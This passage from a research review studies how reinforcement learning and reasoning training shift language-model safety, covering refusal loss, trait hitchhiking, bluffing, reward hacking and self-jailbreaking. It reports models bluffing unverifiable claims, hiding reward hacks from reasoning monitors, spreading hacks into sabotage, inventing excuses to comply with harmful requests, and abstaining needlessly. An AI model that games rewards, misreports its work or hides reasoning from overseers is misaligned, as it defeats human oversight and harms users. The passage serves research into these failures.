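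Training on GSM8K never rewarded the model for inventing a tool, so selection could have caused the rise only by reinforcing a broader habit of always producing a result. Forgetting could also have caused it, because the arithmetic data contained no examples of a model admitting that it couldn't do something. Yin and colleagues removed the reasoning step only from the tool training. Removing it from the GSM8K training would show whether arithmetic practice is enough to cause the rise or whether the model also has to reason.

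## When a reward selects against refusal or honesty

Reinforcement learning makes a kind of response more common if it earns more reward than the alternatives, and rarer if it earns less. Refusals should therefore become rarer if they earn less than other responses to the same prompt. In the theoretical part of *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues calculated how large this effect can be, and used the result to argue that RLVR can leave safety unchanged.

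### The optimum under a KL penalty

Take one prompt and sort the model's possible responses into kinds. Before training, the model gives a response of kind $r$ with probability $p(r)$. Responses of that kind earn an average reward of $g(r)$, and a share $s(r)$ of them are safe. Training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ looks for new probabilities $q(r)$ that maximize

$$F(q)=\sum_r q(r)\,g(r)-\beta\sum_r q(r)\log\frac{q(r)}{p(r)}$$

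To find them, give each kind of response the weight $w(r)=\exp(g(r)/\beta)$ and define

$$q^*(r)=\frac{p(r)\,w(r)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the parent model's responses. Solving this for $g(r)$ and substituting it into $F$ gives

$$F(q)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}[w]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$$

Only the last term depends on $q$. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $q^*$ is the optimum. The best strategy is to multiply the parent's probability for each kind of response by exp(reward/$\beta$) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

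The average safety at the optimum is $\mathbb{E}[sw]/\mathbb{E}[w]$. Subtracting the parent's average safety gives the change:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[sw]}{\mathbb{E}[w]}-\mathbb{E}[s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

Safety falls when the safer kinds of response tend to receive lower rewards, and rises when they tend to receive higher ones. The proof by Cho and colleagues shows that the right-hand side is the exact change in safety, although they present it as an upper limit on the size of the change.

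Suppose a model answers a certain prompt half the time and declines the other half. Answers earn a reward of 1 and are safe 60% of the time. Declining earns 0 and is always safe.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Weight of answering relative to declining | Share of responses that answer | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 88% | 0.65 |
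| 0.1 | 22,026 | over 99.99% | 0.60 |

With $\beta=1$, the covariance is −0.172 and the average weight is 1.859. Dividing the first by the second gives a change in safety of −0.092. With $\beta=0.1$, the model almost never declines, so its safety is essentially the safety of its answers. If the reward were 1 for declining and 0 for answering, safety would rise to 0.89 at $\beta=1$.

Cho and colleagues trained their own 32B model with $\beta=0.001$, the same value used for R1-Zero. If training reached the optimum for that value, a difference of one percentage point in success rate would multiply the relative odds of two kinds of response by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the penalty would hardly restrain the model. The 32B model gained very little in mathematics, so its training evidently stopped far short of this optimum. Stopping early probably did more than the penalty to keep it close to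 the model it was trained from.

### Prompts outside the training set

Cho and colleagues prove that safety doesn't change if safety and success are statistically independent across the kinds of response. This is correct, because independence makes the covariance zero, but the assumption is close to the conclusion. If safe responses are rewarded no more and no less than unsafe ones, favoring the successful ones will leave safety unchanged. The more important question is whether independence holds in practice.

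Their main reason to expect independence is that a well-designed reward is zero outside the tasks it targets. Every response to a harmful request would then earn 0, so training would weight them all equally and the model would keep its parent's behavior on that request.

However, the training objective doesn't include harmful requests. It averages both the reward and the KL penalty over the training prompts, which in these runs are mathematics problems, so strictly the theorem covers only the safety of the model's answers to mathematics problems. The proof also optimizes each prompt separately, which assumes that the model can change its responses to one prompt without affecting any other. A neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update that makes a correct solution more likely can also change how the model responds to a request for bomb-making instructions, and the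 objective doesn't measure or limit that change.

The small OLMo 2 model lost 6 to 18 points of refusal after arithmetic training, so such side effects can be large. The formula doesn't show whether they come from selection or forgetting.

Cho and colleagues also give a bound for cases where independence fails. Safety can't change by more than

$$\sqrt{\chi^2(q^*\,\|\,p)}=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{q^*}{p}-1\right)^2\right]}$$

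In the example above, the bound is 0.46 at $\beta=1$, five times the actual change. At $\beta=0.1$ it is 1.0, which allows any change because safety ranges from 0 to 1. The bound would also apply to a harmful prompt if someone measured the divergence there, but training does nothing to keep that divergence small.

### What happens when the reference model moves

The calculation assumes that the penalty always refers to the original parent. DeepSeek, however, replaced R1-Zero's reference model every 400 steps. Suppose that training reached the optimum in each of these periods. The model at the end of one period would become the $p$ of the next, and after $K$ periods the probabilities would be

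$$q_K(r)\propto p(r)\exp\left(\frac{K\,g(r)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the same result as a single period with the penalty weight reduced to $\beta/K$. In the example with $\beta=1$, safety would be 0.71 after one period, 0.65 after two and 0.60 after five. R1-Zero trained for 26 periods, or 10,400 steps. The calculation shows why the penalty could only slow the drift from V3-Base, but it isn't a forecast of how far R1-Zero moved, because training won't have reached the optimum in every period.

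### Measuring the change between checkpoints

A related formula works for any prompts and doesn't require training to reach an optimum. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for the step from one checkpoint to the next. Let $s$ score how strongly a response shows some trait, and let $\omega$ be the probability of that response after the update divided by its probability before. Since $\omega$ averages 1 over the earlier checkpoint's responses, the average level $T$ of the trait changes by

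$$\Delta T=\mathbb{E}[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}[s]=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

Biologists know this as the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average value of a trait between generations. To use it, researchers sample the earlier checkpoint's responses to a fixed set of test prompts, score them for the trait, and compute each response's probability under both checkpoints. The prompts could be harmful requests that never appeared in training.

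Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, to solve multiple-choice arithmetic problems. Each prompt included an answer suggested by another person. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, but the share of correct suggestions varied from 10% to 90% between runs. After training, the team gave the model wrong suggestions and measured how often changing the suggestion changed its answer.

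| Correct suggestions in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong suggestion |
|---|---|
| 10% or 25% | None |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The problems had four options, so a suggestion that was right 25% of the time was no better than a random guess. When suggestions were right more often than that, some models learned to follow them, even though the rule for giving rewards never changed. In a control run without suggestions, the model learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly, so the arithmetic was not too hard for it. Soubki and colleagues call a trait that spreads in this way a hitchhiker. Their formula predicted the average change to within 0.016 in every condition.

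The Price equation is an identity, so the close match doesn't identify the cause. The covariance would also be negative if supervised fine-tuning on harmless text made refusals rarer, with no reward involved. Soubki and colleagues' use of "selection" therefore includes losses that would count as neglect. The comparison between runs is stronger evidence, because the team changed how well the trait predicted reward and the trait appeared or failed to appear accordingly.

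### Why guessing beats admitting ignorance

A reward can select directly against admitting ignorance. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, as in the earlier arithmetic example, any guess that might be right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know".

Now suppose that each wrong answer costs $c$, and that the model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right. Guessing then earns

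$$p-c(1-p)$$

on average, which is positive only when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, guessing is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%. A penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75%. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trace this rule to a 1970 paper by Chow on when a classifier should decline to decide, and credit Kalai and colleagues (2025) with stating it for language models.

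GRPO favors guessing over abstaining only on questions that the model sometimes gets right, where a lucky guess scores higher than an abstention in the same group. The habit of guessing may then carry over to questions the model can't answer, which would explain the results of Shi, Zhao and Song's standard run.

A large penalty for wrong answers can also make a model abstain from questions it could answer. Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics with such penalties. The model was initially right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so abstaining gives a higher average reward than answering when the penalty is above $0.701/0.299\approx2.3$. In both runs with a penalty of about 9, the model ended up saying "I don't know" to at least 80% of the test problems, most of which it could have solved. In the only run with a penalty of about 3, it kept answering.

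In principle, a model trained with a penalty of 9 for wrong answers should abstain only on problems where it has less than a 90% chance of being right. But an update that makes abstaining more likely on one problem also makes it more likely on others, so the model can end up abstaining even on easy ones. Selection can therefore produce false claims of ignorance as well as of knowledge.

### When a bluff earns more than an honest attempt

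Bottman and Oblomkov's main experiments concern another kind of dishonesty, making claims that a checker can't verify. Suppose a model has to say whether a program is correct or buggy. If it says "buggy", it must give an input that makes the program fail, and a test can confirm the failure. No test can fully confirm that a program is correct. The model therefore earns $b$ for any answer of "correct" and $r$ for "buggy" with a valid counterexample. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns $b$, while an honest attempt earns $r$ with probability $p$, the chance that its counterexample works.

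In a group of $n$ responses to a buggy program, of which $k$ are bluffs, the expected advantages are

$$A_{\text{bluff}}=\frac{n-k}{n}(b-pr),\qquad A_{\text{attempt}}=-\frac{k}{n}(b-pr)$$

Suppose a bluff and a correct honest attempt both earn a reward of 1 ($b=r=1$), and honest attempts are correct 70% of the time ($p=0.7$). If two of eight responses are bluffs, a bluff gets an advantage of +0.225 on average and an honest attempt gets −0.075, so training favors bluffing. Bottman and Oblomkov predict that honesty persists when an honest attempt earns more on average than a bluff, which is when $pr/b$ is above 1.

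They tested this on two code models, on the abstention task above, and on logic puzzles. In the puzzles, the model gets some facts and rules and must say whether a goal follows from them. The honest answer to an underivable goal is "underivable", with a list of everything that does follow. To imitate the code tasks, the reward gives $b$ for answering "derivable" without a proof. A run counted as collapsed if, at the end of the run, the model gave the honest verdict on at most 20% of the underivable puzzles, and as surviving if it did so on at least 60%.

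No run with $pr/b$ above 1 collapsed. Below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model could improve. To show this, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with probability equal to the model's success rate before training. The two rewards had the same expected value at the start, but only the checker rewarded getting better at proofs.

| Puzzle and $pr/b$ | Honest at the end, checker | Honest at the end, lottery |
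|---|---|---|
| Two-step proofs, 1.07 | Both runs survived | The one run survived |
| Two-step proofs, 0.95 | 68% to 85% in four runs | All four runs collapsed |
| Two-step proofs, 0.93 | One of two runs survived | The one run collapsed |
| Three-step proofs, 0.92 | 20% to 47% in three runs | 0% to 0.2% in three runs |

When the ratio started at 0.95, honesty in the checked runs initially fell to between 6% and 48%. Over the same period, the model's success rate on new puzzles rose from 77% to about 87%, which brought the ratio above 1 while the model was still making enough honest attempts to learn from. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between bluffs crowding out honest attempts and those attempts getting better. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the checked runs survived and all nine lottery runs collapsed.

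This limits what the covariance at the start of training can predict, because the two rewards began with the same average difference between honest answers and bluffs. The starting model matters too. The three-step model ended 78% to 82% honest when it was first trained with rewards only for valid proofs and lists, compared with 20% to 47% at the same payoffs without that earlier training.

### The pull of other questions

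Updates on correct programs complicate the threshold. There, "correct" is the right answer, and learning to give it also makes the model likelier to call buggy programs correct. Bottman and Oblomkov derive a condition that includes this pull:

$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b}>1+\kappa$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the success rate, weighted toward questions on which the model still gives both verdicts, and $\kappa$ is the pull from questions where the unverifiable verdict is right, relative to the push from questions where it is wrong. $\kappa$ starts large and shrinks as the model settles on its answers to the questions where the unverifiable verdict is right. A single update makes the model more honest only if the condition holds, so a run just above the original threshold should become less honest before it recovers.

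The puzzle runs showed this dip at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, where honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then climbed to at least 94%. The code models' honesty fell nearly to zero at a ratio of 1.25 and was still recovering when training ended. One code model trained without correct programs called 92% of buggy programs buggy by step 10, compared with 26% when correct programs were included. By step 30, however, it also called every correct program buggy.

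Increasing the reward for the honest verdict had a similar drawback. Before training, the two code models called 80% and 74% of correct programs correct. Training at a ratio of 2 barely changed these rates, but training at 3 reduced them to 45% and 52%. A test that used only buggy programs would have missed this decline and shown an improvement in honesty. Similarly, a refusal test that contains only harmful requests would miss an increase in refusals of harmless ones.

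The theorem in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* doesn't cover these measured shifts in behavior on questions that the reward was not meant to affect. The models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and Bottman and Oblomkov measured most of the limits from one run each. They also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which DeepSeek used. They calculate that including it would move the threshold for the two-step puzzles from $pr/b=1$ to $r=b$, where $pr/b$ is 0.77. The numerical threshold therefore doesn't apply directly to R1's training.

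### What the model still represents after collapse

A model that calls every goal derivable may have lost the ability to tell which ones are. To check, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate derivable from underivable puzzles using the model's internal activations from before reinforcement learning. They then applied the probe unchanged to ten collapsed models.

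Given one derivable and one underivable puzzle, the probe still scored the derivable one higher 92% to 99% of the time. The models had therefore kept the distinction but stopped reporting it, so Bottman and Oblomkov call the behavior bluffing rather than a loss of knowledge.

However, training had also shifted the probe's scores toward "derivable", so with its original cutoff the probe misclassified 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles. A monitor using that cutoff would have missed most of the bluffs. In the runs that stayed honest or recovered, the probe was still 91% to 99.6% accurate with the original cutoff.

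### Reward hacking in production training

Ordinary programming rewards have a similar weakness, because a program can pass the tests without doing what the developers wanted. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied how learning such shortcuts affects a model's other behavior, using coding tasks from Anthropic's training. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on the tasks, through synthetic documents or the prompt, and then trained it on them with reinforcement learning. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the tasks did not reward, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage research code.

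The reward directly favored cheating, which earned a passing score. Sabotage earned no reward, so it must have spread from the cheating. When the training prompts described the shortcuts as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misbehavior. Forgetting alone is therefore a poor explanation, because the model went through reward training and learned the shortcuts in both cases. What it learned about other situations seems to have depended on how the prompts described cheating. The team gave the model the knowledge of how to cheat, so the study shows that this spread can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary reasoning training.

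Soubki and colleagues suggest countering an unwanted trait by subtracting a penalty for it from the reward. This can go wrong, as it did in a Google training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

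Those last two figures are shares of the hacks, not of all tasks. If the 26% rise in suspicious features means 26% more hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly discussed hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. On that assumption, the penalty mostly failed to stop hacking and greatly increased the number of hacks that someone reading the traces would miss.

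Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. Selection by the penalty is therefore the most likely explanation, although the run was small and wasn't part of any production model.

The result supports Chua and Evans's suggestion that rewards based on the whole response can teach models to leave out what influenced them. It may also matter for R1, because the safety reward in *DeepSeek-R1* was based on the trace as well as the answer. That reward could have taught R1 to reason more safely, or only to write less about unsafe ideas. Researchers would have to test R1 before and after the 400 training steps that used that reward to find out which happened.

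### How to identify selection in a released model

A trait can become rarer during reinforcement learning without the reward selecting against it. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so the reward can directly select against a trait only if some of those answers have it and others don't. To test for this selection, researchers could sample a group of answers to each training question from the checkpoint before reinforcement learning, and compare the average reward of answers with and without the trait.

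Researchers can test admissions of ignorance this way, since models sometimes answer mathematics problems with "I don't know". Mathematics problems contain no harmful requests, so to study refusal, researchers would have to find a related habit that varies between answers, such as questioning whether the problem makes sense. They would then have to show that training makes this habit rarer and that refusals fall along with it.

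Soubki and colleagues' work suggests that such measurements can predict the direction of a change. In another experiment, they tracked 15 internal features of a 2B Qwen model as it trained on arithmetic word problems. Features associated with higher reward before training generally became more active, and those associated with lower reward generally became less active. The lottery experiments show that this early measurement can't predict where a long run will end, so researchers would need to repeat it at later checkpoints.

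The strongest test is to repeat the reinforcement learning stage and change only the reward. One run could use the original reward and another could give out the same average amount at random. If refusals fell equally in both, the reward for correct answers would not be the cause. If they fell only with the original reward, selection by that reward would be a more likely cause, but the model would also have learned more in that run and might have changed more from the model it was trained from. Researchers should therefore compare checkpoints with equal KL divergence from that starting model, measured on the harmful test prompts.

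Tools for separating these pressures are still new. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published in December 2026, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework intended to measure how much each training pressure contributes to a trait becoming more common.

To run the full test on R1, an outside team would need DeepSeek's training questions, its reward models and the checkpoint from before each reinforcement learning stage. OLMo 3 is a better candidate because its developers published the intermediate checkpoints. Its Think model became safer during reinforcement learning, so a run with random rewards could show whether the reward strengthened refusal or the unsafe rate would have fallen anyway.

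## Inside the trained model: switching reasoning off and tracing refusal

If a reasoning model complies with a request that its parent would have refused, training may have erased the parent's tendency to refuse, or only suppressed it, so that the model still has the tendency but something stops it from affecting the answer. Researchers have looked for suppressed refusals by switching a model's reasoning on and off. This shows how writing a reasoning trace changes the answer, but not the effect of training, because the model has its trained weights in both conditions. Other researchers read the model's internal activations to see whether it still recognizes harm when it complies.

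### Refusal without a trace

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek's six distilled models with different amounts of reasoning. To remove reasoning, they opened the trace and closed it at once, so the model had to answer immediately. For a short trace, they supplied one sentence saying that the model could answer without thinking much. For a long one, they replaced the ending with "Wait" each time the model tried to end the trace, until they had done this ten times or the model had written 10,000 tokens. The table shows the share of safe responses to 310 harmful requests from the StrongReject benchmark.

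| Distilled model | No trace | One sentence | Usual trace | Extended trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 95.2% | 71.2% | 19.2% | 31.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 99.7% | 94.2% | 36.4% | 42.2% |
| Llama-8B | 99.7% | 98.1% | 46.6% | 61.3% |
| Qwen-14B | 99.7% | 99.4% | 42.8% | 73.2% |
| Qwen-32B | 99.7% | 99.7% | 50.5% | 76.4% |
| Llama-70B | 99.7% | 99.7% | 55.3% | 86.9% |

Every model was far safer without a reasoning trace. But every model was also safer with an extended trace than with its usual one, so safety does not simply fall as reasoning gets longer. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a very long trace gives the model more chances to reconsider.

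Part of the safety gain from removing the trace comes from the scoring, because the judge, Llama Guard, read the trace along with the answer. Jiang and colleagues also judged the two parts separately, in a set of responses that also included the full R1. Both parts were safe in 41.1% of responses and only the answer was safe in another 22.4%, for a total of 63.5% with safe answers. That is still far below the rates without a trace, so removing the trace also changed the answers.

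Five of the six models had base models as parents, so they inherited little tendency to refuse. They may instead have learned to refuse from the non-reasoning examples in DeepSeek's fine-tuning data, some of which came from V3's own fine-tuning data. If many of those examples had an empty trace, an empty trace could prompt the model to answer as V3 would.

Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026) give better evidence in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* because they tested four models trained from instruct models. They also measured refusals directly, with GPT-4o as the judge. The last column below follows from their StrongReject results.

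| Reasoning model | Parent refuses | Refuses with trace | Refuses without trace | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 95.2% | 37.3% | 79.8% | 73% |
| OpenThinker-32B | 95.0% | 46.0% | 88.5% | 87% |
| s1.1-32B | 95.0% | 49.4% | 64.8% | 34% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 95.6% | 89.2% | 99.2% | All |

OpenThinker regained most of its lost refusals when it couldn't write a reasoning trace, so training had not erased them. s1.1-32B regained only about a third. Either training had weakened its refusal in a way that doesn't depend on the trace, or the forced format itself interfered with refusing.

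The content of the trace seems to matter as well as its length. When Zhao, Sui and colleagues replaced s1.1-32B's traces with short summaries written by GPT-4o, its refusal rate rose only from 49.4% to 54.0%. OpenThinker-32B's rose from 46.0% to 65.0%, still well below its rate without a trace.

On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, R1-Distill-Llama-70B refused 28.3% of requests with its usual trace and 89.1% without one. Its parent refused only 19.5%, so a habit inherited from the parent can't explain the higher rate, and removing the trace shouldn't be treated as a return to the parent. Removing the trace also cut the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 71.6% to 41.2%. Neither team's benchmarks included harmless requests that sound dangerous, so some of the extra refusals could reflect indiscriminate caution.

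### Qwen3 with thinking on and off

Alibaba's original Qwen3 models have a built-in switch for reasoning, so researchers don't have to force an empty trace. Latif and colleagues compared four sizes with reasoning on and off, judging only the final answers. Turning reasoning on raised the rate of unsafe answers from 47.1% to 52.8% for the 0.6B model, from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7B, from 16.4% to 18.9% for the 4B and from 18.3% to 20.0% for the 8B. The 8B model's increase narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.0535). If a response also counts as unsafe when only its trace is unsafe, the increases range from 5.2 to 13.4 percentage points.

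Thinking also made models less safe in most other tests. On 2,000 harmful WildJailbreak requests, *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports that thinking raised the share of harmful answers from 32.3% to 35.6% for the 14B model and from 30.9% to 41.5% for the 32B. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that on the plain requests of the AdvBench benchmark, the 8B model gave safe responses 99.0% of the time without thinking and 97.3% with it. In the same test, the rate for Pangu-Embedded-7B, another switchable model, fell much further, from 99.8% to 75.0%. But *SafeRBench* (2025) reports that thinking made mid-sized Qwen3 models safer and made only the smallest and largest riskier. *SafeRBench* also scored how dangerous and usable the responses were, which may explain some of the disagreement.

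Thinking had the opposite effect on false answers to factual questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested models on SimpleQA and on FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts. The table shows its results for Qwen3-8B alongside those from two refusal tests and the invented-tool tests by Yin and colleagues.

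| Qwen3-8B | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, test by Latif and colleagues | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| Hallucinated tool use, no tools available | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| Hallucinated tool use, irrelevant tool available | 36.2% | 56.8% |
| False answers, SimpleQA | 77.1% | 30.0% |
| Correct answers, SimpleQA | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| False answers, FRAMES | 64.3% | 37.4% |
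| Correct answers, FRAMES | 8.3% | 17.0% |

With thinking on, the same model complied with somewhat more harmful requests and misused tools more often than with thinking off, but it gave far fewer false answers. On SimpleQA, nearly all of the improvement came from abstention, which rose from 19.1% to 66.7% while accuracy barely changed. On FRAMES, the model also got more answers right, presumably because a reasoning trace helps it combine facts.

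Zhao, Hooi and Ng's prompt told the model to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". When they left out that instruction, Qwen3-8B's rate of false answers on SimpleQA exceeded 90% even with thinking on. Thinking therefore seems to help this model follow an instruction to abstain, but doesn't lead it to abstain unprompted.

Qwen3-8B's pattern doesn't hold for every model. Under the same instruction, thinking reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's abstentions on SimpleQA from 58.3% to 29.5% and raised its false answers from 29.1% to 48.1%. It was right on about 30% of the questions it attempted without thinking and 32% with thinking, so it answered more often but not much more reliably. With thinking, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 20.1% to 41.4%, and its false answers fell from 24.5% to 14.9%.

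Once thinking is on, more of it can lead a model to answer questions that it would otherwise decline. Zhao, Hooi and Ng asked GPT-OSS-20B when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of a professional association. At its low reasoning setting, the model considered several years and then declined to answer. At its high setting, it started with "maybe in 2005", invented supporting evidence, grew more confident and gave the wrong year. Across SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new false answers at higher settings were on questions that the model had previously declined. Jung and Gonen saw the reverse in the same model when they asked about things that don't exist, so the effect also depends on the kind of question.

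An average can stay the same even when some results improve and others get worse. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) describes cases where Qwen3 answers correctly without thinking but incorrectly with it. *HalluWorld* (2026) reports that with thinking, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate fell from 3.7% to 1.7% on questions it could answer by reading the supplied text carefully, but rose from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions about cause and effect.

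Switching reasoning off does not cleanly isolate the effect of the reasoning trace. Developers train both modes, so a difference between them may come from the examples used for each mode rather than from the trace. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) also finds that switchable models still do some reasoning in the answer when thinking is off, which would make the measured effect of a trace too small.

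### Reasoning toward an excuse

A reasoning trace can lead a model to comply with a request it might otherwise refuse. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that models often recognize that a request is harmful and then invent a reason to help anyway. In one example, s1.1-7B was asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details. In its trace, the model called this a serious crime, then suggested that the user might be a security professional testing defenses, though the user had not said so, and went on to answer. In other traces, models assumed that a request was for fiction or education, or speculated that the act might be legal somewhere.

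Yong and Bach tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on StrongReject. They were three s1.1 models, two R1-distilled models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning, Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL and the small programming model RStar-Coder. GPT-5 judged the final answers. The reasoning models gave unsafe answers to 60% to 95% of the requests, while their comparison models did so for fewer than 5%. Depending on the model, 20% to 60% of the unsafe answers followed a trace containing an invented excuse.

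An answer counted as unsafe if it contained even one useful detail, which helps explain the high rates. Also, not every reasoning model was compared with the model it was trained from. Both R1-distilled models were trained from base models, so a rate below 5% probably belongs to an instruct model built on the same base. Yong and Bach compared Nemotron with an instruct model, though they acknowledge that it was trained from an R1-distilled model. The s1.1 comparisons are more direct, because those three models were trained from the instruct models they were compared with.

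The s1.1 models learned from only 1,000 reasoning examples in science, mathematics and puzzles. Yong and Bach found none of the usual excuse phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", in those examples, so the models didn't copy the excuses from their training data. They may have learned a more general habit of looking for an interpretation that lets them continue working on the problem.

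In more than 85% of the traces with an excuse, the model also stated that the request was harmful or illegal. When asked to classify the StrongReject prompts, three of the reasoning models labeled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. All of those prompts are harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. The statements in the traces are therefore better evidence that the models recognized the harm.

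To see what changed internally, Yong and Bach identified two directions in the activations of s1.1-7B's parent. One separated complying from refusing, and the other separated requests the model represented as harmful from those it represented as harmless. The two directions were nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Yong and Bach then measured how far s1.1-7B's activations lay along each direction.

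At the end of a harmful prompt, before s1.1-7B had written anything, its activations already pointed strongly toward compliance, while those of the model it was trained from pointed strongly toward refusal. Reasoning training had therefore changed the model's response to the prompt before the reasoning trace began. Excuses in the trace then pushed the model further toward compliance. In 102 traces that the researchers had labeled by hand, the compliance score rose by 3.1 on average after a sentence containing an excuse, and the perceived-harm score fell by 2.9. When the researchers had the model rewrite the sentence without an excuse, the compliance score changed by only −0.2 and the perceived-harm score by 0.1.

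The researchers also increased the activations for perceived harm just after an excuse, and the model then refused more often. This suggests that a lowered perception of harm helps cause the unsafe answer. The result is weaker evidence that this usually happens, because a large enough increase might make a model refuse almost anything.

### The drop before the answer

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, looked for the point in the trace where a refusal disappears. They trained a probe to distinguish refusals from ordinary responses using a model's activations. For an activation vector $h_j$ at token $j$, the probe's refusal score is

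$$P(\text{refusal}\mid h_j)=\sigma(W^\top h_j+b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned from examples and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The probe learned from 256 examples and was more than 95% accurate on new ones. The team then applied it to every token of a model's trace.

In models that did badly on safety tests, the refusal score rose as the model read and reasoned about a harmful request, then leveled off about as high as in safer models from the same families. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens of the trace, which are fixed text that marks the end of the reasoning. The team calls this drop the refusal cliff. Safer reasoning models, including Phi-4-reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no cliff, so reasoning training does not always produce one. When the team cut traces short in two R1-distilled models, the cliff shrank and the models refused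 more often, much as Jiang and colleagues had found.

The team traced much of the fall to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. At the end of the trace, most heads supported refusal or had little effect, but a few strongly lowered the refusal score. When the team switched off the 3% of heads that lowered it most, fewer than 10% of the model's answers were harmful. Two R1-distilled models usually gave harmful answers 19% to 38% of the time on the same benchmarks.

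This suggests that those heads help cause the unsafe answers, although the effect may not be specific to refusal. Yin, Leong and colleagues note that heads often serve several purposes and that removing many of them can make a model's output collapse. A judge that looks for harmful content would count garbled text as safe.

The probe may also have learned to detect harmful subjects instead of upcoming refusals, since its refusal examples came from harmful prompts and its ordinary examples from harmless ones. The high scores during the trace would then show only that the model represented the request as harmful, not that it was about to refuse. Yong and Bach's finding that recognizing harm and refusing have separate directions makes this plausible.

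### How much data restores refusal

Three of the teams that studied refusal also tried to restore it by fine-tuning on safety examples. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the 1,000 examples used for s1.1-7B and repeated the fine-tuning from the same parent. The other two teams fine-tuned finished R1-distilled models. The rates below show how much each method improved refusal, but they can't be used to rank the methods because the benchmarks and judges differ.

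| Model | Safety examples | Benchmark | Unsafe before | Unsafe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 50 | StrongReject | 80.2% | 4.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 700 | JailbreakBench | 31.2% | 3.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 700 | JailbreakBench | 32.0% | 5.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40,000 (SafeChain) | StrongReject | 63.6% | 46.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 40,000 (SafeChain) | StrongReject | 53.4% | 37.7% |

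Yin, Leong and colleagues chose their 700 examples, about 1.7% of a set of 40,000, by finding the requests with the largest drop in refusal score. Training on the full set lowered the unsafe rates to 1.0% and 2.5%, only slightly below the rates with 700 examples. But Yong and Bach picked their 50 examples at random from a set of 1,000, so repairing a model with few examples doesn't necessarily depend on choosing them by the drop in refusal score.

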